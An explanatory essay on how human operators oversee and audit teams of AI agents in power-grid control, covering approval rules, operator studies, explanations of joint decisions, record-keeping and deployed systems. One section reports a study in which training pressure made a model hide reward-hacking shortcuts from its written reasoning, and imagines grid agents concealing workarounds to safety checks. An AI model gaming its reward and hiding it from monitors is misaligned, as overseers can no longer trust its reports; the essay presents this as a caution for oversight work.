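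If an operator doesn't review a plan in time, a veto rule lets it go ahead, while an approval rule holds it back. Suppose an operator reviews 70 per cent of plans in time and recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 100 harmful plans, the operator stops 56. Under a veto rule the other 44 go ahead, including 30 that nobody reviewed. Under an approval rule only 14 go ahead. But the operator also fails to review 30 out of every 100 sound plans in time, and under an approval rule these may start too late to prevent an overload. Approval is therefore safer if a wrong action is more dangerous than doing nothing, and a veto is safer otherwise.

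Limits set in advance need to apply to the agents' combined actions as well as to each agent. If 200 batteries may each change their output by 0.5 MW without further approval, their total output can change by 100 MW, which an operator who approved "half a megawatt" may not have intended.

When operators take over in an emergency, they have little time to understand a complex situation. *Situation Awareness in RTO* (2026), an online experiment on driving trains remotely, tested takeover requests that direct the driver's attention to the most critical part of the scene. Such requests had already shown promise in research on cars. On a grid, a similar request could name the overloaded line and the minutes left. It should also list the agents' unfinished commitments, because an operator who doesn't know that a battery is already committed to absorbing 12 MW for two hours may assign it to something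 else.

### What the experiments measured

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished. Four needed no help, two asked a question only about the last tasks, and two asked for help more often. The average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

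Three of the operators also did larger tasks and rated the tool, giving it 92 for usability and the lowest possible score for workload. The researchers had chosen two of the three because those two had done especially well in the first part, so these ratings probably make the tool look better than it is.

The test shows that experienced operators can navigate GridOptions. It had no comparison without the tool and did not measure whether operators made better decisions with it. The eight participants were the tool's entire user group, but they are a small sample of the operators who might use such a tool elsewhere. Even if the eight were representative of those operators, a test of eight people with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

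*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) compared work with and without advice, but with only one participant. He was familiar with control room work and solved seven simulated grid problems in a replica control room at a US government laboratory. In some trials, an early neural network prototype called ACAT recommended remedies. In the others, he had only the operations manual, which allows 15 to 30 minutes to correct the more serious voltage problems.

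The operator was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In three of those, he worked with ACAT first and without it on a later day, so practice could explain the difference. In the fourth, practice should have made him faster with ACAT, because he had already solved the scenario without it in 468 seconds, but he took 918 seconds. His second solution changed the grid only about half as much, which may be due to ACAT's advice or to having seen the problem before.

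The participant said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified places by number, but operators know substations by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, and he solved every scenario without doing so. His heart rate suggested a higher mental load with ACAT in several scenarios, although he reported little difference in workload. Better wording might quickly make the advice easier to interpret, but it would not improve the recommendations themselves.

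*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 41 participants, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty used the ordinary alarms and procedures, and 21 also received recommendations on what to do. Each participant dealt with three faults, including a failure in the reactor's temperature control.

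During critical alarms, the group with recommendations had pupils about 5 to 9 per cent smaller, after adjusting for differences at the start. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers see this as strong evidence of a lower load. Pulse rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly between the groups. Pupils also react to light, and only one group had the extra panel on its screen, so the result would be more convincing if another measure agreed. A lower load also doesn't show that operators made better decisions, since an operator who accepted everything without thinking would have a very low load.

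Students are a reasonable choice for a first test of an interface, and they far outnumber operators. But they lack operators' years of manual work, so they may gain more from good advice and be less able to spot bad advice. Even the remote driving experiment, with 160 participants, included only 28 working train drivers.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to people, who also have to take over when the automation fails. These are the hardest cases, and people are less prepared for them because the machine now does the routine work that kept them in practice. While the automation is working, people are supposed to monitor it, but they are bad at paying attention for long periods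 when almost nothing happens.

She added that the first generation of supervisors may do well because they learned the job by hand. Their successors will not have had that training. A company could therefore conclude from ten good years that its arrangement works, even though those supervisors are retiring.

In their paper on an assistant for control room operators, Marot and colleagues write that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the system and gradually lose their deep knowledge of the grid, which could be catastrophic when the system fails. They propose regular training and continued practice in solving problems by hand.

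The newer studies support the part about hard cases. At TenneT, the operator had to deal with the overload that the forecasts had missed, and then explain it without help from the software. In the hardest of the seven American scenarios, the simulator's contingency analysis failed to find a solution, so the participant had to manage without it. However, ACAT did provide advice in one of his two attempts, and his solution then left no violations, while the attempt without ACAT left a very small one. A second program can help when the first fails, provided that the same event does not disable both.

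The studies hardly test the claim that operators lose their skills. In the GridOptions study, some operators skipped the last step, looking up the switching actions, because they already knew them. Bainbridge expected the first generation of operators to have this manual knowledge. To find out whether it fades, researchers would have to follow operators for years and occasionally have them solve problems without the tool. The American experiment took three part-days and the sessions at TenneT were short, so neither could detect such a change.

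The argument may also be too pessimistic for a power grid. An operator may see only a few serious overloads a year, which is little practice even without automation. A simulator could present several in an afternoon, and agents could help create realistic ones. Whether automation erodes skill then depends largely on whether the company pays for the training time, even when the control room is short of staff.

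### Relying on advice too much or too little

Operators over-rely on an agent when they accept advice they had good reason to reject, and under-rely on it when they reject sound advice. Accuracy alone does not show which error an operator is making. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and 5 are harmful. An operator who accepts all of them is right 95 times. Another who rejects 4 of the harmful ones and 10 sound ones is right 89 times. The second operator is probably the better safeguard if one bad plan can start a cascading failure.

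A useful test must therefore include bad advice and count the two kinds of error separately. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test had no situation in which GridOptions gave poorer advice, so it could not have revealed over-reliance.

Asking people how far they trust a tool also does not establish how much they will rely on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions, and distinguishes it from what they actually do. An operator who reports moderate trust in calm weather may approve everything during a storm.

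The American participant relied too little on ACAT in some respects. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted it less than the manual on every component of trust the researchers measured, including some where he got better results with it. But he was right to distrust its advice to cut off customers, and raising his trust without improving that advice would have made him a worse operator.

The operator's most instructive mistake came from trusting his own judgment. In one scenario, he found a solution in the test simulator that removed every violation. On the console that stood in for the real grid, he left out one switching step because he was confident that the rest would be enough, and violations remained. A guard that recalculates the effect of the actual commands might have prevented this, but an approval screen would not have, because he changed the plan after checking it.

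### One operator and many agents

Suppose a team of agents sends an operator 40 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to review. The reviews take 120 minutes, so even two operators would have no time left for maintenance, phone calls or breaks. One operator who can spare half of each hour has 45 seconds per proposal.

Three minutes may be optimistic. With ACAT, the American participant typically took ten minutes or more to understand a problem, test a remedy and carry it out, although he was much faster in some scenarios. Agents would do part of this work, but the operator would still have to do the checking.

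A busy operator also builds up a queue. If proposals arrive at random and each review takes exactly three minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = 3 × r / (2 × (1 − r)) minutes

where r is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up.

| Proposals per hour | Review time per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
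| 18 | 54 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 20 or more | 60 minutes or more | Keeps growing |

At 18 proposals an hour, the operator could in theory review them all, but many proposals would miss a fifteen-minute deadline. Waits would be even longer in practice because proposals would come in bursts, such as when one lightning strike gives several agents a reason to act.

Rail dispatchers could face a similar problem. An assistant at the German network company DB InfraGO generates recommendations every minute, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. Where the company has dispatchers, they accept or reject each recommendation and tell a signaller their decision, usually by phone, according to a DB InfraGO engineer in Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. Hard-wired protection prevents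 either of them from authorising an unsafe movement, so the dispatcher can concentrate on delays, and answering quickly is much less dangerous. A grid operator who approves a switching plan has no equally complete protection, since relays act only after a problem has begun.

Agents can reduce the number of reviews by negotiating first and submitting a joint plan instead of separate proposals. If 40 proposals become five plans that take eight minutes each, the operator needs only 40 minutes an hour to review them. But the operator no longer sees most of the alternatives the agents rejected.

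In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) describe programs that negotiate short reservations of track. Fixed rules settle conflicts, and no train can wait forever. Dispatchers can read the reasons for local decisions and adjust the rules within set limits, but do not have to approve each movement. In five simulated disruptions, every train got through, whereas a deliberately weak baseline ended in deadlock each time. The researchers did no user studies, so it is unknown whether a dispatcher under pressure would notice in time that a rule needed adjusting, or could tell which one.

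Operators who supervise several agents also have to work out which of them gave bad advice. Suppose a switching agent's plan at 10:00 uses up a line's spare capacity, a battery agent makes a harmless change at 10:20, and the line overloads at 10:25. The operator may blame the battery agent because it acted last, and then reject its sound proposals for the rest of the shift. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies how people misplace blame in this way, using a game in which two AIs, one for attack and one for defence, advise a player who has 30 seconds per decision. Grid operators have more time and know their system far better, so the size of any effect in the game would not carry over directly. A log that links each overload to the actions that contributed to it would still be useful to anyone who supervises a team of agents.

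### Should agents wait for approval?

One reason to let agents act without approval is speed. In the 2003 blackout, thirteen important lines tripped in less than five minutes after Sammis–Star. An operator who spends three minutes on each proposal could have reviewed only one in that time. Waiting for approval in such a situation is often the wrong decision. Another reason is the number of devices. If 5,000 home batteries each adjust their output once an hour, nobody can approve the adjustments one by one. If a company required this anyway, either thousands of batteries would go unused or the operator would click "approve" without reading.

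These arguments apply to fewer cases than they seem to. Many overloads leave operators ten or twenty minutes to act, and operators can approve a plan hours before anyone needs it, as in the same-day pattern from TenneT. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to move human judgement earlier, but not to leave it out. Operators can also approve a total for all 5,000 batteries, though someone must then check what the batteries could do together, including in unusual conditions, which is harder than reviewing a single action.

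Those who want to keep operator approval point to novel events, in which an operator may know something that no agent's data contains. Koster describes how operators at TenneT coordinate even routine switching with people on site, because switching can endanger maintenance staff nearby. An agent that calculates only power flows could propose a plan that is electrically sound but puts someone in danger. An operator might also question why a line damaged in last night's storm still has its full rating.

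But approval only helps if the operator has different information from the agents or has time to question theirs. The operator who approved the ten agents' plan, which was based on an outdated rating, had neither. Information about crews and storm damage should also go into the agents' data wherever possible, so that the team's safety does not depend on one person's memory.

The other argument for approval is accountability, which Marot and colleagues also give as one reason for rejecting a fully autonomous grid. Approval at least ensures that a person who can explain the decision has seen it. But a hurried approval may only put the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. A grid company can answer for limits it set in advance just as well as for individual approvals, and perhaps better, because it had time to study the limits.

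The studies with operators are too small to settle this dispute, and none of them compared approval with the alternatives on a live team of agents. But agents take too many actions for operators to approve every one. It seems best to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, affect another company's area or could endanger people on site, and to let agents take small, quick and reversible actions within limits set in advance.

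The company also has to decide what happens if the operator does not answer. In the windy district, only the 30 MW switching plan waits for approval. If there is no answer after fifteen minutes, the wind farm could cut another 30 MW while the hydroelectric plant replaces that power. This wastes wind power and costs money, but it gets the south line back to its rating in time without carrying out a switching plan that nobody has checked.

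## Why joint decisions are hard to explain

An operator with fifteen minutes to approve the 30 MW switching plan in the windy district may ask why the wind farm also has to cut its output by 8 MW. The answer has to be short. It should show that the plan is safe on current data, identify the limit that forces the cut, and include what would make the cut unnecessary.

An engineer who studies the decision the next day, perhaps because the wind farm's owner has complained, has more time and wants to find the part that needs fixing. That usually means rerunning the decision. After a blackout, an investigator has months but only the surviving records. They have to establish which agent had which data when, what the operator saw, and whether anyone has changed the records since.

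### Several true reasons for one cut

Every agent in the district had a true reason for what it did. The battery's agent offered 12 MW because the battery could take no more. The neighbour's agent rejected the 50 MW switching plan because the loss of one transformer would have overloaded another. The wind farm's agent cut 8 MW because it had a contract to do so. None of these reasons explains why the cut was 8 MW, which is the 50 MW minus 30 for the switching and 12 for the battery. The 30 MW figure depends on a transformer in another company's area, and the wind farm's agent may never have received a message about it.

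Other teams of agents leave even less evidence of how they reached a decision. When agents coordinate through prices, they form the plan over dozens or even thousands of rounds, and no single message contains the decision. Agents that learned to cooperate in a simulator may exchange no messages during the event.

A full explanation may also need data that the neighbouring company wants to keep private. Even an accurate explanation can mislead if the agents used wrong data. When the ten agents planned around an outdated rating of 400 MW, a correct account of each agent's calculation would have made the plan look safe.

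### Prices, messages and what-ifs

If the agents coordinate by price, the prices of the limits already explain the decision. Suppose cutting wind power costs 40 euros per megawatt-hour, including replacement power from the hydroelectric plant, and using the battery costs 10. One more megawatt of capacity on the south line would save 40 euros an hour, and one more megawatt of battery would save 30. The operator can see from this that the line forces the cut and that a bigger battery would reduce it.

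But the price of the neighbour's transformer limit is zero, because the 30 MW arrangement leaves the transformer with spare capacity. Suppose the rejected plan would have overloaded it by 15 MW. A limit 15 MW higher would have allowed that plan and saved 8 × 40 + 12 × 10 = 440 euros an hour. The price doesn't reflect this saving because it measures the effect of small changes, and a switch can only be open or closed. The explanation therefore leaves out the limit that did most to shape the plan.

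A message log would contain the neighbour's refusal, and the reason for it if the agents have to give one. The log for this decision might have a dozen entries, which an engineer could read in a few minutes. A log of price coordination is much harder to use. If ten agents each send one number in each of 100 rounds, the log has 1,000 entries and no reasons. Logs also contain only what the agents sent, so a refusal based on an outdated model of the transformers looks the same as a sound one.

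An engineer can get further by changing one thing in a simulator and running the decision again. The result depends on what the other agents do next:

| Change | The others keep to their parts | The others negotiate again |
|---|---|---|
| The battery's agent refuses | South line stays 12 MW over its rating | Wind farm cuts 20 MW |
| The operator rejects the switching | South line stays 30 MW over | Wind farm cuts 38 MW |
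| The neighbour's agent accepts the 50 MW plan | South line is 20 MW under | Wind farm cuts nothing |

The right-hand column is more useful to an operator choosing between plans, and the middle column to an engineer trying to isolate one agent's effect. The best short answer to the operator's question, given in the last row, is that the wind farm has to cut 8 MW because the neighbour's grid could not safely take the larger plan.

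To produce this table, the company needs a copy of the grid's state at that moment and working copies of all the agents, including the neighbour's. The results are also harder to interpret if the agents choose partly at random. If the cut varies between 5 and 11 MW when the engineer repeats the decision with nothing changed, a move from 8 to 10 MW after a change is weak evidence that the change had an effect.

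### Dividing the credit

Changing one agent at a time can also miss a cause. If the district had two batteries, and either could supply the 12 MW alone, removing just one of them would change nothing. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by adding each agent to every possible group of the others and averaging the difference it makes. For agent i in a team of n agents, it is

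φᵢ = sum over groups C without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here |C| is the number of agents in the group and v(C) is the group's result. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the link to what-if questions, since each term compares a group's result with and without the agent.

Without any help, the wind farm would have had to cut 50 MW. It actually cut 8, so the other agents saved 42 MW of wind power. The battery accounts for 12 MW whichever agents join it. The switching saves 30 MW, but only if the neighbour's agent agrees to it. The switching agent's value is therefore:

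| Group it joins | Weight | Wind power it saves (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 1/6 | 30 |
| Battery | 1/6 | 0 |
| Neighbour and battery | 1/3 | 30 |

The weighted sum is 15 MW. The neighbour's agent also gets 15 MW and the battery's agent gets 12 MW, so the shares add up to the full 42 MW. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists this as one of the formula's properties, along with equal shares for equal contributions and nothing for an agent that contributes nothing. Because the shares add up to the total, they are better suited to dividing a payment than Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

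The result is an odd explanation of the cut. The neighbour's agent gets credit for saving 15 MW of wind power, although the wind farm only had to cut power because that agent refused the larger plan. Both statements are correct, but the formula compares the neighbour's consent to the smaller plan with no consent at all, while the operator wants to compare it with consent to the larger plan. The choice of v and the starting point therefore determines much of the answer.

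In this example, a simple calculation gives the result for each group. With learning agents, researchers have to estimate it from many simulated runs. According to *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), the resulting values are average contributions and cannot explain a particular action. The paper gives the number of groups to evaluate for a whole team as n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12 for three agents, 5,120 for ten and about 10 million for twenty.

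### Summaries of what a team usually does

Researchers can also describe a learned policy by observing how it behaves. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a method for teams whose agents each see only their own surroundings. A program lists each agent's tasks in the order it completed them in a simulated run, then merges the lists into one diagram. A task that two agents perform together appears once, with both agents' names. Arrows link tasks only where their order is known. For nine robots with seven tasks, the diagram of one run had 8 nodes, while a set of separate diagrams for the robots had 534, though that set covered 100 runs.

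The program can also answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. For a "when" question, it compares situations in which the agents did the task with situations in which they did not, and looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the two. For the wind farm, the answer might be that the neighbour's agent must have rejected a plan and that the battery *may* need to be full. The program uses "may" when it could not determine whether a condition came before or after the cut.

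This makes uncertainty explicit, but it can leave an answer with nothing certain in it. In a warehouse task with four robots, the program found 153 possible conditions for a "when" answer and no certain ones. The nine robots produced a different diagram in each of 100 runs, although the number of arrows took only six values. Because a summary also describes the team's habits, an operator could learn from it that the wind farm often cuts output in such cases, but not why it should cut 8 MW tonight.

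Jennings proposed describing a team by its commitments and conflicts instead of its messages. In the windy district, an operator might read that the switching agent and the neighbour's agent disagreed about the third route, that they settled on 30 MW, and that the wind farm is committed to an 8 MW cut until the north line returns. This version is probably the easiest to use because it includes what the agents still have to do and when they may stop. It is accurate only if the agents follow explicit commitments. If a program wrote the same sentences about a learned policy, they would describe a negotiation that never took place. Jennings expected his approach to produce better explanations, but his experiments did not test how well people understood the team.

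### Explanations people like and explanations that predict

An explanation should help people predict what the team will do in a new situation. In two studies, Boggess and colleagues tested whether their explanations did this, and also had participants rate them for qualities such as satisfaction, completeness and trust. The earlier study, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), was about robots whose joint policy took account of all their states. Participants in both studies came from university mailing lists and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each saw both versions of an explanation, in varying order, and answered questions about search-and-rescue robots.

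| Study | Participants | Comparison | Correct answers | Significantly better ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | Chart of tasks v animation | 1.8 v 0.9 of 2 | Completeness only |
| 2022 | 116 | Answers limited to relevant facts v unfiltered answers | 5.2 v 2.3 of 6 | All seven qualities |
| 2025 | 20 | Summary of the whole team v separate diagrams for each robot | 4.25 v 3.1 of 6 | Completeness only |
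| 2025 | 21 | Answers with "may" conditions v merged answers for each robot | Higher for all three kinds of question | All seven qualities |

Participants answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart, yet on average they rated the animation slightly higher for understanding and trust, though these differences were not statistically significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed watching the robots move. In the 2025 test of summaries, participants saw their scores before giving ratings, and most of the ratings still barely differed. A grid company that chose an explanation screen by asking operators which one they liked could easily pick the wrong one. A pleasant but uninformative screen might also lead operators to rely too much on bad advice.

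The unfiltered answers in the 2022 study did especially badly. One linked a drone's rescue of a victim to whether a ground robot had detected a fire, but left out that the drone needed a ground robot's help. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, guessing would have produced about 2.4 correct answers out of 6, so these explanations were no more useful than having no explanation.

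The good results have limits. In a typical question, participants read a rule about when a robot acts and then applied it to a map, which shows that they could use the rule but not that they could foresee a case it leaves out. The participants were mostly young adults working on small maps, and operators may reason differently. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* that people reconstruct an agent's policy in different ways in different contexts, and that summaries can work better when they match the way people reason.

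A test for the windy district could follow the same design. Operators would read an explanation of the wind farm's 8 MW cut and then say how large the cut would have to be if the battery were unavailable. Anyone who understood the plan should answer 20 MW.

### Can an agent's written reasoning be trusted?

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reflect what led to the choice, so it may not replace the other methods. For example, the agent that awards the contracts might write that it chose the wind farm as the cheapest remaining option. That gives the operator an answer in plain language, but the operator cannot assume it is the actual reason. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that justify an outcome afterwards from explanations that provide testable evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

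Training can make this problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

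If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, and the number left out of the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and thought the model was improving. The same could happen at a grid company that penalized agents for writing about ways around an N-1 check, because some agents might keep using the workaround and stop writing about it.

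Other training methods can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* cites a 2026 finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that a common penalty for keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself led to unfaithful reasoning. Some models may also do less of their reasoning in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that works partly outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

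Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning, so the text can give an engineer a good lead, which the engineer then has to check. When Anthropic studied harmful behaviour in several models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it treated their reasoning transcripts with caution and also looked at how the behaviour changed in similar runs and in runs with something removed. An engineer could triple the wind farm's price and repeat the decision several times. If the agent still chooses the wind farm when cheaper options are available, price was not the real reason.

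### Records that allow someone to check

All these methods depend on records from the time of the decision. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, and the article deals with uses such as demand forecasting and maintenance planning. Teams of agents would make the reconstruction harder. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports regulators' warning that growing use of AI in public utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

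Saving the agents' messages is not enough to explain a joint decision. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on models that can give different results each time, and on data, configurations and policies. If the supplier updates the switching agent on Tuesday, an engineer who replays Monday's decision on Wednesday is testing a different group of agents from the one that made it.

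Al-Refai and colleagues call for records of the tools each agent used, logs that reveal any tampering, numbered versions of policies, notes of changes to an agent's memory, and clear ways for people to override the agents. For the 8 MW cut, the company would have to keep at least:

- the measurements and line ratings the agents used, with the date of each rating
- the version and settings of every agent, and any random numbers it drew
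- the bids, the rejected 50 MW plan and the neighbour's reason for refusing it
- the screen the operator saw, and the time of the approval
- the commands the agents sent, and the flows the meters recorded afterwards

In the ten-agent case, the dates of the ratings would have revealed the outdated entry, which no account of the agents' reasoning could have revealed. The record of what was on the operator's screen protects the operator, because it shows what they could have noticed. The neighbouring company holds part of the evidence, so the two companies need synchronised clocks and an agreement to share their logs after a fault. The law may require some of these records anyway.

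A company can test before a blackout whether its records are good enough to explain the agents' decisions. Once a month, it could pick a routine decision at random and have an engineer who was not on duty work out from the records alone why it was made. If the engineer cannot explain why a wind farm cut its output by 8 MW on an ordinary day, an investigator is unlikely to be able to explain the decisions that led to a cascading failure.

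## What deployed systems have done

In early 1994, the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola began using seven cooperating agents to diagnose faults in its transmission grid and plan how to restore supply. The agents came from ARCHON, a European research project, and ran in the grid's control room in Bilbao.

### Seven agents in Bilbao

A serious fault sent hundreds of alarms to the control room, and operators had to interpret them from experience. Iberdrola already had an expert system, a program that follows written rules, to diagnose faults from these alarms. When more precise data became available, Iberdrola's engineers judged that extending this program would cost more than building a second one. They kept the old program, added new ones, and gave each a layer of software for exchanging results with the others.

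| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Disturbance detector | Recognises a fault in the stream of alarms and passes the alarms on |
| Snapshot agent | Corrects the record of switch positions and calculates the power flows |
| Blackout area agent | Works out which equipment lost supply first |
| Older diagnosis agent | Looks for the faulty equipment, using alarms with imprecise times |
| Newer diagnosis agent | Does the same with exact times, and looks for relays and switches that malfunctioned |
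| Restoration agent | Plans how to restore supply |
| Interface agent | Shows the results to operators and takes their instructions |

Suppose a short circuit hits a line, and the first alarms are consistent with a fault in the line, in a busbar or in a transformer. The agents would handle it like this:

1. The disturbance detector establishes that the alarms do not come from planned maintenance. It sends them to the older diagnosis agent and the blackout area agent, because its list of the other agents' interests includes both.
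2. The older diagnosis agent lists all three suspects. The blackout area agent finds that the transformer never lost supply. The faulty equipment must lie inside the area that lost supply first, so the older diagnosis agent drops the transformer.
3. The alarms with exact times arrive later. The newer diagnosis agent uses them to draw up its own list, with the line at the top. The older agent receives this list and checks the line first.
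4. The snapshot agent has meanwhile calculated the flows on the damaged grid. Once the diagnosis agents name the line, the restoration agent plans around it. If they later name the busbar instead, it makes a new plan.
5. The interface agent shows the operator the early suspects, then the confirmed fault, then the plan. The operator can change the plan, simulate its effects, or ask for a new one that includes particular actions.

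The two diagnosis agents had different weaknesses. The older agent's alarms could have times that were wrong by five seconds, which obscured the order in which relays had acted. The newer agent's alarms had exact times, but the company's communication channels gave them low priority, so in a large disturbance they could arrive late or not at all. The newer agent made better diagnoses when its data was complete but could do worse than the older one when data was missing. When both were running, operators saw the diagnosis on which the two agreed, and if one failed, they saw the other's. The older agent could also work without the rest of the system, though more slowly and less reliably.

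This is a better backup than two copies of one program, which would make the same mistake from the same data. But all the agents depended on one control system for their measurements, so a wrong switch position recorded there could have misled several of them at once.

When the system had been in service for little more than a year, its builders reported that the agents produced better results together than alone, and produced some results sooner. They published no figures for accuracy or time saved. They also found that fairly simple cooperation was enough for a significant improvement. The agents mostly followed rules about which agents needed which data, without making the full joint commitments described in Jennings's Joint Responsibility model.

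The builders acknowledged the system's drawbacks. Each of the main agents held a model of the entire transmission grid, which took a lot of memory and slowed searches. Each also applied nearly the same knowledge everywhere, although relays on the 400-kilovolt lines were more reliable than those on the 132-kilovolt lines, and the north-western grid, which had once belonged to a separate company, used different relays. The builders planned to give each agent a smaller part of the grid. They had no experience with systems of hundreds of agents, and suspected that a designer of one might have to merge some agents again. They also wanted the system to keep the data its agents exchanged, so that engineers could trace errors and audit decisions.

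### What grid companies use today

Five current systems show how far grid companies now let software go:

| System | Task | Authority level | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, Netherlands | Suggest substation arrangements that relieve congestion | Advise | By 2024 |
| Outage agents, California | Check requests to take equipment out of service | Advise | By 2026, after a pilot in 2025 |
| Active network management, Orkney | Limit generation on a distribution grid | Act alone within limits | Since 2009 |
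| NAZA, France | Limit generation in a small area of the transmission grid | Act alone within limits | Rollout under way in 2025 |
| Optimizer Autopilot, Switzerland | Activate balancing power | Act alone within limits | Since 2025 |

Only the Californian system clearly consists of several agents that divide up a job. The other four are single programs or local controllers, but they are still good evidence of how much authority deployed systems have, because three of them act without waiting for human approval.

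### GridOptions and its shortlist

GridOptions looks for ways to relieve congestion by rearranging nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe how it searches:

1. With simplified equations, the program calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement at each time of the next day, both in normal operation and after the loss of each component.
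2. It discards arrangements that would break a limit, and prefers those that operators could leave in place for many hours.
3. It looks for the cheapest sequence of arrangements through the day, where "cost" combines heavily loaded lines, the number of switching actions and the complexity of the arrangement.
4. It groups similar sequences and keeps 20 to 30 that are good in different ways.
5. The simulator that TenneT already uses in its daily work recalculates these with the full equations, and the operator compares the results on a dashboard.

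The third step depends on the weight given to each objective. Suppose one arrangement leaves a line at 98 per cent of its limit at noon, while another brings it down to 85 per cent but takes two switching actions. If each percentage point above 80 adds a penalty of 1 and each switching action adds a penalty of 4, the total is 18 for staying put and 5 + 8 = 13 for switching, so switching is better. If each switching action adds 8 instead, the total for switching rises to 21 and staying put is better. The program repeats the search with many random sets of weights and offers a range of results, rather than estimating the operators' preferences.

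The first version TenneT deployed in its control room tests only a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The full search took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of plans every day before they could safely use one. The developers run the wider search separately on past days and update the shortlist about once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators.

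Fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. That would bring a line forecast at 108 per cent of its limit back under it, but not one at 130 per cent. On one day, switching two substations in the morning removed the predicted overloads at all but one time step. Viebahn and colleagues also report a significant improvement on the plans operators often consider, but left the detailed comparison over many congested days to a later article. These results were calculated from forecasts, so they are good evidence that the plans would help if the forecast were right.

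GridOptions is not always right. During Koster's visit to TenneT, an overload appeared that no forecast had shown. The operator traced it to a plant that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 MW. A tool that plans from declared schedules cannot prepare for that. In 2025, Koster described GridOptions as at an early stage of development, with operators using its suggestions to check their own judgement. Koster and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that it still has no way to receive an operator's objections and search again.

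### California's outage agents

Owners of power stations and lines have to ask permission before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. The California ISO runs the grid for most of California and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. In its reliability role, it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a report on a panel discussion at a 2026 engineering conference.

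The California ISO and its software supplier, OATI, built a team of agents for this work:

- The workflow agent reviews the next day's outages each night and flags anything unusual.
- The advisor agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, and cites the documents it used.
- The recon agent watches critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change.
- Further agents combine these functions, and start when an event or the coordinating program triggers them.

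A coordinating program lets the agents share what they know about a case. Staff see the evidence for each recommendation and make the decision.

In July 2025 this was still a pilot. Staff were testing four agents one at a time because they wanted to check accuracy before assembling a large system, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The developers had trained the underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures, and invented test cases to check them. By the 2026 conference the agents were in production. They process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, and staff find procedures in seconds instead of minutes.

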